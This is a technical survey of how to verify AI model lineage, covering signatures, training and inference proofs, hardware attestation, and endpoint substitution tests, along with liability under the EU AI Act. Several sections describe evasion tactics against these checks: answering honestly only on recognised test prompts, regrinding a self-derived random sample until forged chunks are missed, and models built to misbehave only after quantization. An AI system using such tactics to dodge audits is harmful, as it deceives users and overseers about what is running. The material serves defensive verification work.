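A developer can sign a statement about a stage without special hardware. Software companies already sign similar statements about how they build programs. A common format, *in-toto*, records the inputs and outputs of each step, and SLSA is a framework of graded rules for protecting the build process. *Sigstore* links a signature to an ordinary login, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and stores it in a public log. Its certificates typically last only ten minutes, so developers don't have to guard a signing key for years.

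*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that signs models through Sigstore. Signing Llama-3.1-405B, whose files take up 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing. The signature lets a customer check who published the files and whether anyone has altered them since. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how the publisher made the model.

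They also propose a commitment to the training data that lets a developer prove later whether a particular document is in the dataset, without revealing the rest. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds. However, a developer could leave a document out of the commitment and train on it anyway, so the commitment is useful evidence only if a training proof, an attestation or a trusted auditor ties it to the training run.

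Trust in a signed statement depends on who signs it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform where the operator signs the statements instead of the developer. Developers can upload data, a base model and settings, but not their own code, and the platform runs and records the training. The customer has to trust the operator, which could have the backing of a government consumer protection agency. This arrangement is less flexible, since the prototype supports only a few approved kinds of training and none for language models.

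A company that downloads models also needs a rule for what to do when evidence is missing. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that admits, blocks or quarantines each model. Publishers would sign claims about the data, code, software versions and settings, and bind them to the hash of the model file. They would also sign claims relevant to using the file safely, such as its format and malware scan results. If a model arrives unsigned and in a format that can run hidden code, the gate quarantines it and lists the missing evidence.

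Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos have planned their tests but not yet run them, so there are no measurements of how well the gate works or how much it slows a company down. The gate checks that a claim has a valid signature and belongs to the right file, but a false claim about the training data could pass. They also concede that the gate may miss subtle backdoors.

A bare claim is the weakest evidence, because the customer has only the developer's word for it. Most public documentation of models consists of such claims. Vandendriessche and colleagues classify *model cards*, the descriptions developers publish with their models, as self-declared statements.

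Internal records can be more detailed without being better evidence for outsiders. The Shenzhen team's *SLAI T-Rex* software keeps manifests for five stages (continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, file conversion, deployment and evaluation), with one copy beside the output and another in a central registry. But the manifests contain paths and identifiers, not hashes or signatures, so anyone who can edit the files can forge even a link with the highest confidence label. Engineers can also register old runs, which helps them compare experiments but means an entry's date proves little. The team reports no tests of whether the system would catch a false entry.

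### Writing down the assumptions

Every entry in a mixed record should contain commitments to the stage's inputs and outputs, and should state the kind of evidence, exactly what it supports, and the assumptions behind it. The C2PA standard, which documents the origin of images and other files, could hold much of this information. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends that a fine-tuned model's signed manifest list its base model and dataset as ingredients. Intermediate checkpoints can have their own manifests, and developers can add an attestation of the training environment.

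A proved stage and an attested stage must refer to the same weights, just as two proved stages must. If the proof uses a salted commitment and the attestation uses a file hash, the attested program can compute both from the same weights and include them in its signed report. This avoids a separate linking proof, but the customer must rely on the hardware for the link as well as for the stage.

The assumptions accumulate along the chain. If $A$ denotes a set of assumptions, then

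$$A(\text{output}) = A(\text{stage}) \cup \bigcup_i A(\text{input}_i).$$

Suppose the proof of the supervised stage assumes a sound proof system, and the evidence for the preference stage assumes honest chip makers. The conclusion that P came from B then depends on both assumptions, although the conclusion that S came from B depends only on the first. If two independent pieces of evidence support the same stage, such as an attestation and a checkpoint log that an auditor has checked, the record should list them as alternatives, because the customer needs to accept only one. Listing the assumptions behind both as required would make the record look weaker than it is.

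A developer could prove that an attestation's signature is valid and use recursion to fold this into one proof for the whole chain. The result would look purely cryptographic, but it would still depend on nobody having stolen the chip maker's key. The public statement of a recursive proof should therefore list every assumption the proof depends on.

Any single grade for such a record would mislead. Five of six stages may be proved, but if the last one isn't, the proofs establish nothing about the deployed weights. Grading the record by its weakest evidence is better, but it requires ranking kinds of evidence that have no common scale. Users could reasonably disagree about whether a record based on proofs is stronger than one based on attestations. A bank may trust Intel and worry about a bug in a new proof system, while a foreign government may distrust Intel and trust the proof system, because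 its own experts can examine the proof system but can't inspect Intel's factories.

Proofs and attestations also fail in different ways. A stolen chip key could let someone forge attestations for many models at once, while a flaw in the proof software might affect only one kind of stage. Multiplying the probabilities that each stage is sound doesn't give a reliable figure for the whole record, since nobody knows those probabilities and the same failure can affect several stages.

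### The record for the example model

Suppose the developer trains a low-rank adapter in the supervised stage and folds it into B to get S. Xia and colleagues consider adapter training the natural place to start with proofs, since most of the model stays fixed. The developer also proves the merge and the rounding, and uses hardware attestations for the preference and reinforcement stages. One outside company supplied the reward model V, and the other team has signed a statement about R′. A realistic record might then look like this:

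| Entry | Evidence | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of B | claim, with a dated public hash of B | B's developer told the truth |
| B → S | stage proofs for training and folding | sound proof system, correct software, binding commitments |
| S → P | hardware attestation | honest chip makers, safe keys, no tampering with the server, a correct training program |
| S → V | statement signed by V's maker | V's maker told the truth, and nobody misused its account |
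| P → R | hardware attestation that covers attempts and rewards | as for S → P, and a correct grader and environment |
| B → R′ | signed statement, and a difference proof | the other team told the truth; for the difference proof, as for B → S |
| R, R′ → M | merge proof | as for B → S |
| M → Q | rounding proof | as for B → S |

The customer can look up what each conclusion requires:

- *Q is the rounded average of R and R′.* This needs only the cryptographic assumptions.
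- *R came from B by the declared stages.* This also needs the assumptions about hardware and programs.
- *Both of M's parents came from B.* This adds the other team's honesty, though the difference proof shows that R′ is at least close to B.
- *No stage after B used a certain dataset.* This adds the honesty of V's maker.
- *No stage at all used it.* This adds the honesty of B's developer.

A customer who distrusts the chip makers can rely only on the first conclusion, but still knows that S came from B and that R′ is close to B. If the whole record had a single grade, the customer couldn't tell which conclusions still held.

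### Pretraining, the largest unproved stage

Pretraining uses most of the computing power, but in almost any record it will be only a claim. The substitution test shows that proofs of later stages still hold relative to B, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues go too far when they argue that "if pre-training is not verifiable, nothing downstream is". Their argument does hold for conclusions that cover the whole history, such as the total computing power used or the absence of a dataset from training.

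Their proposal, from June 2026, is meant to make pretraining verifiable without proving every update. Once the trainer has registered its plan, data and starting weights, the protocol has three parts:

1. *A proof at the start.* The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer performs one update on them and proves that it followed the registered plan.
2. *Records during training.* At every update, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer, and the trainer publishes the hashes. Network devices also hash the traffic between servers.
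3. *Sampled proofs.* The auditor picks an update and some of its results. The trainer repeats that update and proves that the chosen numbers follow from the committed ones.

The starting proof would also pass if the registered weights were a stolen model, so the record still needs a public seed to show that the weights were random.

Unlike most training proofs, these would cover the GPU's own floating-point operations, so the developer wouldn't have to train in fixed-point arithmetic. Sampling is what makes this affordable. For most large matrix products, the auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most

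$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}.$$

But one of the matrices in the example has about 268 million entries, so the check would detect a single false entry in it only about once in 58,000 attempts.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cost 2–10% more, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run, before counting the proofs themselves. Most of the increase comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. By their figures, 1,024 GPUs would take about seven hours to produce a sampled proof of one complete update and about three and a half minutes to prove one layer, so the auditor could check only a small fraction of the run. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), two older systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, also prove only randomly chosen parts of training. As with checkpoint logs,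 random checks of this kind would usually miss a swap of the weights at a single update.

None of these costs has been tested in practice, and the estimate of 36 months to a deployable prototype depends on solving some hard problems. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has proved a backward pass in ordinary floating-point arithmetic for a full language model. They call this the riskiest part of the plan and say that failure would force a redesign. They also expect hardware faults to cause 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and a cheater could try to disguise changes as such errors. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

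### Signing now or waiting for proofs

Researchers disagree about what developers should do until training proofs become practical. Meiklejohn and colleagues judged in 2025 that no training proof had scaled to large models with reasonable overhead. They want developers to start signing models immediately, because attackers already upload malicious models and impersonate well-known developers. Signing wouldn't prevent these attacks, but a public log of signatures would help developers notice when someone published a model in their name.

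Few developers may bother to sign their models. Hugging Face already lets them sign their uploads, but fewer than 2% of its models use the feature. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose removing the need to manage keys and making signing the default when a developer uploads a model. That seems more promising than another optional feature.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a different adversary, a trainer who breaks a law or an international agreement. A signature is little help against a trainer who signs false statements. They also object to relying on hardware attestations, because a handful of companies control the designs, and governments that distrust each other can't base an agreement on one firm's chips. They estimate that developing special chips for verification would take six to ten years.

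This objection also applies in part to their own design. The preferred version uses network devices that an auditor owns, but early adopters would use network cards with signed firmware and so would have to trust the cards' makers. Neither version can observe traffic between GPUs inside one server. They consider attestation by the GPU as one remedy, but that would make the design depend on a chip maker again.

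An ordinary developer has good reason to sign its checkpoints now, even if it eventually wants proofs. Signing and dating each checkpoint and a commitment to the data takes little computing power, but the developer can't do it later without falsifying the date. A developer that keeps the checkpoints, data and random seeds may be able to prove some stages years later, and the early commitments would show that it hadn't chosen the data afterwards.

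## Connecting the final checkpoint to the service people use

The example's record ends at the file Q, but users only send prompts to an endpoint and get text back. None of the proofs from B to Q covers that text. If the host loaded the unrelated model U instead of Q, every proof would still be valid.

Suppose the model multiplies its weights by the input (2, 1) and adds the results. Q's codes (4, −7) give 1, which becomes 0.161 after scaling, while U = (3, 2) gives 8. A user who receives 8 and doesn't know Q's weights has no reason to suspect anything.

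The missing link is a statement about a particular answer $y$ to a particular prompt $x$. The host has to show that it knows weights $W$ such that

- the final commitment in the record opens to $W$, and
- $y = \mathrm{Infer}(W, x, \text{settings}, \text{rand})$, where $\mathrm{Infer}$ is the public procedure for generating text.

A host that wants to save money can substitute a cheaper model in ways that are hard to notice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes hosts that randomly mix the cheaper model's answers with the advertised model's, or that use the advertised model only for benchmark questions they recognize. Checking a few well-known test questions is therefore not enough to detect substitution.

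### Proofs of inference

The host can prove the statement directly. For a model with 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues put the time to prove one forward pass over 2,048 tokens at just under 15 minutes. Text generation needs a forward pass for every new token, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that proving 2,000 tokens one at a time would take about 18 days.

Newer systems prove the finished text instead. A single pass over the prompt and answer gives the model's prediction at every position, and the proof shows that each token follows from those predictions. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to prove 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small Gemma 3 model. Spreading the proving over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. Verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds.

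*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) splits the proof of one answer into parts that run in parallel. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the values that pass between them, just as the proofs of neighbouring training stages share a commitment to the weights. The method was up to 6.84 times faster than an earlier system, zkGPT, which took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that GPT-2 had computed in less than a tenth of a second.

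Some GPU systems handle much larger models. Solberg's figures work out to about 65 tokens per second for a public model with 32 billion weights. The startup Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one GPU and says verification takes well under a second. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable has not named its proof system, so outsiders can't assess its soundness.

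Users don't have to wait for the proof. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, suggest a "predict, then prove" approach, in which the host answers at once and proves the answer later, or only when a user challenges it. They also use the same hash of the weights in proofs of test scores and proofs of answers, so a user can check that the model that answered is the one that passed a safety test.

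### Proving a random sample of the computation

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the cost by proving only part of each computation:

1. The host runs the model and divides the computation into chunks, about two per layer.
2. It *seals* the run by committing to all the values that pass from one chunk to the next.
3. An auditor then picks some chunks at random.
4. The host proves those chunks, plus the first and last, which tie the run to the prompt and the answer.

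Each chunk proof uses the weight commitments that the host registered beforehand, so a chunk computed with another model's weights would fail.

| Model | Chunks proved | Time to seal and prove | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 5 of 27 | 28 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 7 of 47 | 277 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | all 47 | 1,256 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
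| Llama-2-70B, 70 billion | 5 of 163 | 21 minutes | 46 seconds |

The 70-billion-weight test shows that the method can run at that size, but doesn't show that it is practical. Before the host could prove anything, it had to compute the run in fixed-point arithmetic, which took 13.5 hours for a context of at most eight tokens. The prototype also doesn't hide the weights.

In that test, the auditor picked three of the 161 chunks between the first and the last. A single false chunk would go undetected about 98% of the time, while a host that faked 80 chunks would go undetected 12.5% of the time. Running a cheaper model in place of Q would make most chunks false. But a host that wanted to change one answer could run Q honestly almost to the end and then alter the last intermediate values, which might falsify only one chunk.

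Sampling is still more useful here than it was for training, because a host that saves money by substitution has to keep doing it, while a dishonest trainer needs only one false transition in the model's whole history. Even if only one chunk per answer is false, the chance of detection reaches 50% after 37 independent audits and 95% after 160. A user who depends on one critical answer should ask for a full proof.

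As in other proofs, the random choice must come after the commitments. A host that derives it from a hash of its own sealed values can keep changing them until the sample misses the false chunks. Lim and Yong tried this on GPT-2 with two false chunks out of 25 and a sample of ten. The sample should have caught the forgery 65% of the time, but the forger needed only three attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each. The auditor must also accept only one sealed run per answer, or the host could submit several and choose among them afterwards.

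A full or sampled proof may cover a slightly different model from the one users know. The fixed-point version of TinyLlama agreed with the original on the most likely next token at about 85% of positions, close to Solberg's figure for a larger model. The host therefore has to serve the version it proves, and the lineage record needs an entry for the conversion to fixed point.

Lim and Yong also cite an attack in which a provider commits to secret weights chosen to make the computation trivial, and can then give valid proofs without doing the work that customers pay for. A complete lineage record would help prevent this, because the weights in the inference proof would have to match Q, and the training proofs would show that Q came from B by declared stages.

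### Attesting the serving machine

Hardware attestation, described earlier for training, can also cover a server. The difficulty is that the processor measures the software that the machine starts with, while the weights load from disk afterwards. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models on attested servers, gets around this in four steps:

1. It packs the weights into a read-only disk image and computes a Merkle root over the image.
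2. It writes the root into a configuration file and, as Tinfoil's *attestation architecture* explains, puts that file's hash into the command line that starts the operating system.
3. The processor includes the command line in its signed measurement.
4. Whenever the server reads a block of the image, the operating system checks the block against the root.

The signature therefore fixes the weights before the server has loaded them.

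*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server program that hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the digest in the signed report. A customer can trust the digest after reviewing the program's source code, even if the weights are secret. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends the signature to the inputs, the system prompt and the output, so it covers a particular answer. In an Internet-Draft, Sharif proposes a standard format for tying a signing key to a weight hash and a hardware attestation. The server would sign each answer with that key, and a user could later show the signed answer to a court or regulator.

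The digest in the attestation also has to match the record. If Q is public, anyone can rebuild the disk image and compare its root with the attested one. If Q is secret, the signed report can also include the record's commitment, as in attested training.

Attestation slows the service very little. Allen and colleagues report an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. How much protection customers get depends on the GPU generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 leaves its own memory and its links to other GPUs unencrypted, while the newer B100 encrypts both.

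As with attested training, the main weakness is that the host may own the machine and could physically tamper with it. Customers also need to know what the measured software does. *Is private inference real yet?*, a comparison of attested services, found that one provider's measured image gave the operator remote login access in May 2026. A customer could have verified that attestation and still had no protection from the operator.

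### Running the same request again

An auditor who has Q can repeat a request and compare the answers. On ordinary servers, the answers often differ even when the provider is honest. A GPU processes many users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model, always choosing its most likely token, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs.

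The host can prevent this by using the same order of additions for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an implementation by the company Thinking Machines Lab that produced 1,000 identical outputs but took about 61.5% longer than ordinary serving. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep most of the fast GPU routines and pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries. Generating one token for each of 32 requests took 32.6 milliseconds this way, compared with 88.4 for the fixed-order method and 19.4 for ordinary serving.

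Factors other than batch size can also change results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. With one Gemma model, results still changed depending on whether the server processed the prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reused stored results from earlier requests. Their own system gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons, and they used software to check proofs that it would do so in general. It is slower than the ordinary modes of both programs, and its guarantee assumes a fixed hardware and software configuration, so an auditor needs a matching setup.

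Karvonen and colleagues instead allow for small differences. A common sampling method adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.9, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model answers "no". An auditor with the same seed gets the same random numbers, so if the host returned "yes", the auditor would record a gap of 0.3. Rounding differences occasionally produce small gaps, but a different model produces more and larger ones.

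More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest setups. The method distinguished 4-bit copies from the full model almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but smaller changes, such as a slightly higher sampling temperature, sometimes took thousands of tokens to detect or went undetected. It also detected 4-bit copies whose temperature the researchers had adjusted to fool a simpler test based on average likelihood. If the host uses a known seed for every request, an auditor can check any stored answer later, so the host can't identify test questions in advance and treat them differently.

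### Testing an endpoint from outside

Some tests use only the host's answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe one in *API-TAIL* that looks for hosts sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The tester runs the advertised model locally and measures how unlikely each answer is under that model. Honest hosts use different sampling settings, so the test first fits one temperature to the whole batch of answers. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest host would be expected to produce.

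The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. Mei and colleagues then had another model answer 10% of 200 requests, in 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. In 13 of them, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. Each test costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU.

Close relatives were the hardest substitutes to detect, and they matter most for lineage. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced Qwen3.8-27B, the test detected it every time. When the substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, the detection rate was 33% for short answers from one provider and 69% for long ones. For long answers from the developer's own platform, the rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. Endpoints serving 4-bit weights nearly always passed on short answers, so the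 test can't reliably tell Q from M. The experiments also replaced no more than 25% of the answers. If every answer came from another model, fitting the temperature might hide part of the difference.

A host could also answer honestly only when it suspects a test, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. All tests of this kind also need a trusted copy of the model, so if Q is secret, only its developer or an auditor with access to the weights can run them.

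### Several models behind one endpoint

Each method covers a different period, so the link needs renewing at different times.

| Method | What a pass establishes | Cost | What the user must trust | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof of inference | This answer came from the committed weights | About four minutes on one GPU for 16,384 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model | Cryptography and proof software | For every answer |
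| Sampled proof | Randomly chosen parts of the computation were correct | About a fifth of a full proof in the TinyLlama test | The same, and whoever picks the sample | For every audited answer |
| Attested server | Known software loaded the committed weights | Usually a few per cent of speed | Chip makers, the server's physical security and the software | At each connection and after every restart or update |
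| Re-running | The answer matches what the committed weights produce, exactly or within a tolerance | A second run, and slower serving if the match must be exact | An auditor with the weights | Continually, on randomly chosen answers |
| Outside test | A batch of answers resembles the reference model's | Cents in fees and a few GPU-minutes | The tester and the reference copy | Continually, because it covers only the tested batch |

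Attestation is easy to renew because the hardware performs most of the steps when the server starts. NVIDIA notes that this adds no delay to individual requests. In Tinfoil's *simple attestation architecture*, the user's software checks the attestation before it sends any data. Frequency matters more with outside tests, because a test on one random day each week would miss a one-day substitution six times out of seven.

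Many services choose among several models, for example by sending easy questions to a small model or switching to a *fallback* model when the main one is overloaded. The record should then list a final commitment for every model the service may use, each with its own lineage, and every answer should include the identity of the model that produced it. If the host only had to prove that some approved model answered, it could use the cheapest one every time. If the user connects to a router, the router also has to check the attestations of the servers behind it.

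Some hosts keep one base model in memory and add a different low-rank adapter for each customer or request. The weights that produce an answer are then Q plus an adapter, so the link has to cover both. As with adapters that a developer merges into a base, the proof of the adapter's training should start from the model the adapter is added to, here Q rather than the unrounded M.

A public log makes it harder to hide a *silent update*, which replaces the weights while the model's name stays the same. Tinfoil publishes the measurements of every release in a log that allows additions but no deletions. One service in *Is private inference real yet?* also records its configuration changes publicly, and the client software in that review won't connect after a change until its maintainers have approved the new version. The log doesn't show whether the new model is good, but users know that their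 old test results no longer apply.

### What the weights do not settle

Even if Q produced every answer, the service could change its behaviour without changing a single weight.

| Component | What can change with the weights fixed | Can the host record a digest? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A hidden instruction can make the model promote a product or avoid a subject | Yes, with a salt if the prompt is secret |
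| Tokenizer and chat template | The same message can reach the model as different tokens, or with extra instructions around it | Yes, both are fixed files |
| Decoding settings | A higher temperature produces unlikely words more often, and a repetition penalty changes the wording | Yes, along with the seed for each answer |
| Retrieval | Adding or removing a document changes the facts the model can draw on | Yes, for a snapshot of the collection or for the passages retrieved |
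| Tools | A search engine or calculator can return a different result for the same request | For tools the host runs, yes; for others, only for the results |
| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations lead to different answers for different users | Yes, separately for each user |
| Input and output filters | A filter can block or rewrite a message before or after the model processes it | Yes, and a filter that is itself a model needs its own lineage |
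| Agent software | A program decides how often to call the model, which tools to offer and when to stop | Yes, for its code and settings |

A provider's system prompt can change a model's output enough to make the right weights look like a substitution. When Mei and colleagues tested an endpoint whose provider openly added such a prompt, their test flagged it as a different model in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones.

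Anthropic had a more serious problem in 2025, when a bug in its service prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Claude sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, or wrote code with obvious syntax errors, and the bug went unnoticed for weeks. It was in the program that picks tokens from the model's predictions, not in the weights.

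A perfect training record would not have revealed this bug, and neither would a proof of inference that covered the model's predictions but not the choice of tokens. An attestation would have identified the software correctly, but if nobody had found the bug, the software's hash would have been on the approved list. Re-running the answers with a separate, correct program would have had the best chance of catching it. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a milder fault, in which the server ignored the model's predictions for 1% of tokens. Their method could detect it, although the hardest case needed a score that gave more weight to rare, large errors.

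### Committing to the whole configuration

The host could commit to everything in the table as well as the weights. Lim and Yong argue for committing to at least some of it, because hashes of the weights don't identify the tokenizer, the decoding policy or the version of the serving software.

A single hash for the whole configuration, like Song's model identifier, would change if the host corrected a typo in the system prompt, and a customer couldn't tell that correction from a new model. If each component has its own entry in a Merkle tree, the host can update the prompt's entry and show that the entry for Q hasn't changed. A customer who cares only about the weights can then ignore the update, while an auditor who has tested the whole service knows which tests to repeat.

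Secrecy is harder to preserve. A salted commitment hides the text of a system prompt or the rules of a filter, but the log still shows when the host changed them. An attacker who saw the filter's entry change the day after a successful attack could conclude that the host had noticed. The host could publish updates on a fixed schedule, but that would delay urgent repairs or leave them out of the log until the next scheduled update. Outsiders also learn little from a commitment to a prompt they can't read, so someone they trust has to inspect the prompt and sign a statement about it.

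Some components change too often for a public log. A system prompt may contain the current date, a document collection may change every minute, and the memory stored about a user may change after each conversation. It seems most practical to log the weights, software, filters and prompt template by version, and to put everything else in a signed receipt for each answer. The receipt would contain hashes of the complete prompt, the retrieved passages and the tool results, and would refer to the configuration version in use at the time.

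The hashes would take up only a few hundred bytes per answer, but they are useful only if someone keeps the text that was hashed. If the host deletes a conversation at a user's request, it can no longer show what the model received. The user could keep a copy instead, but the copy would have to include the hidden part of the prompt, which the host may not want to share.

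## Dividing responsibility between base developers and fine-tuners

When a deployed model harms someone, each company that worked on it has a reason to blame another. A lineage record is useful evidence in such a dispute, but the parties are usually arguing about three separate questions at once:

- Who carried out which stage?
- Which stage caused the harmful behaviour?
- Who is legally answerable for the harm?

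A complete record establishes which company ran each training stage, provided that each company signs its own entries. Without signatures, a stage proof shows only that someone who knew the weights ran the procedure. Finding the cause of a problem in the deployed model still requires testing checkpoints, and the record helps identify which ones to test. Legal responsibility also depends on duties, contracts and warnings, which a training proof doesn't cover.

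### A dispute over a dangerous answer

Suppose one company releases B, and a second fine-tunes it into S and provides a valid stage proof. A third company rounds S's weights to 4 bits without a proof and hosts the result, H, as a health adviser. A user receives advice from the service to take a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. An investigator tests all three checkpoints on the same 1,000 questions about doses, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. The table shows the share of dangerous answers from each checkpoint under three invented outcomes.

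| Where the behaviour first appears | B | S | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the committed base | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| After the proved fine-tuning | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| After the unproved rounding | 0% | 0% | 5% |

If B already gives dangerous answers, its dated commitment protects the fine-tuner, who can use it to show that these exact weights existed before fine-tuning began. The base developer may reply that it warned against medical use, or that nobody should sell a health service without testing it.

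If the behaviour first appears in S, the base developer can point to B's clean test. The fine-tuner's proof doesn't clear the fine-tuner, who could have followed the declared procedure on bad data. But it rules out worse accusations, such as that the fine-tuner edited the weights by hand or used an undeclared dataset. The proof also commits the fine-tuner to a specific dataset, so an investigator with access to the data can search for wrong doses and repeat the stage without those examples.

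If only H fails, the other two companies can show that their checkpoints passed, while the host can't show that H is a rounded copy of S. That doesn't make the host guilty. If the host kept S and the rounding settings, it can prove afterwards that it made H by rounding S, or the investigator can round S again and test the new copy. If the new copy is harmless, the host has to explain what it was running. If the new copy is dangerous too, some suspicion returns to the fine-tuner, since an attacker can prepare a model that misbehaves only after rounding. If H passes, the cause probably lies outside the weights, for instance in the system prompt.

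A checkpoint that gives dangerous answers 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 test questions. B is also hard to test fairly if it has only been pretrained, because it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering. It could have learned the wrong dose, but the error might not appear until fine-tuning teaches it to answer.

### Keeping checkpoints for a retest

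The last two rows of the table differ only in the result for S. If the fine-tuner has deleted S, nobody can tell these two cases apart, however good the proofs are, because S can't be tested from its commitment alone. Someone has to keep the weights, the salt and software that can still run the model.

Storage costs little, since a checkpoint of even the largest K2-Horizon model takes less than a terabyte. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the fine-tuner may not want a competitor's lawyers to have its weights. It could let an independent auditor run the test on its premises, or answer the questions itself and attach proofs of inference, so that it can't substitute a cleaned-up model for S.

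### When two stages cause the harm together

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's responsibility as the difference it made. If $\theta$ stands for the final weights and $\theta_{-k}$ for the weights that development would have produced without stage $k$, the stage's effect on some measure of behaviour $\gamma$ is

$$\tau_k = \gamma(\theta) - \gamma(\theta_{-k}).$$

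The direct way to find $\theta_{-k}$ is to return to the checkpoint before the stage and run only the later stages from there. This requires the checkpoint and the later companies' data. Zhang and colleagues estimate the stage's effect without retraining, using gradients and optimizer states saved during the original run. In tests with three training stages, their estimates correlated with the results of real retraining at 0.86 to 0.98 for a language model that classified toxic comments, and at 0.55 to 0.84 for a model that classified photographs of faces.

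The method is least reliable for early stages such as pretraining, because its worst-case error grows exponentially with the number of updates between the start of the stage and the end of training. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it can work for large models.

Knowing the exact effect of each company's training may not be enough to divide the blame. Suppose the base model B learned a wrong dose from a web forum but refuses medical questions, and the fine-tuning removes the refusals without adding any medical facts. The final model gives dangerous answers 5% of the time. Removing either the forum text or the fine-tuning would reduce that rate to zero, so each company's work has an effect of five percentage points. The two effects add up to ten points, twice the actual rate. The method of Zhang and colleagues adds up the estimated effects of separate updates, so it can't represent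 this kind of interaction.

Conversely, if the forum text and the fine-tuning data contain the same wrong dose, removing only one may not prevent the harm. Each company could then truthfully say that the harm would have happened without its data.

Tracing a behaviour to particular examples within a stage is harder still, at least in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a known behaviour in a model with 1.5 billion weights and tried to find the training attempts that had taught it. A control that ranked training steps by gradient size, without considering the behaviour, did at least as well as the best targeted method for two of three random seeds. A company blamed for a behaviour on the basis of one such analysis could reasonably dispute it.

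### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts most duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. *Article 53*, in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, requires the provider to

- document the model, including its training and testing, for the authorities;
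- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which set out how it applies the Act but don't bind the courts, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the computing power that trained the original model. If the modifier can neither know nor estimate that figure, the threshold is one third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of $10^{23}$ for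 any other.

Few fine-tuners will come close to the threshold. Even the K2 Team's unusually long supervised stage used only about 2% as many tokens as pretraining. A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the fine-tuner must also assess and reduce that risk.

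The Commission uses "model" to mean something much broader than a checkpoint. If one company pretrains, merges, distils and quantizes, all the results are part of one model's lifecycle, so the company's duties don't depend on which stage introduced a fault. When a customer fine-tunes through a provider's API, it can be unclear who modified the model. The guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor, and a signed record could show who held the weights and who supplied the data.

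Computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards. Pacchiardi, Burden and Martínez-Plumed (2025) consider measuring the change in behaviour directly, but find it difficult to say how much change makes a new model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a hybrid test. Any behavioural test needs the model from both before and after the modification, so the checkpoints behind a lineage record would make such a test easier to apply.

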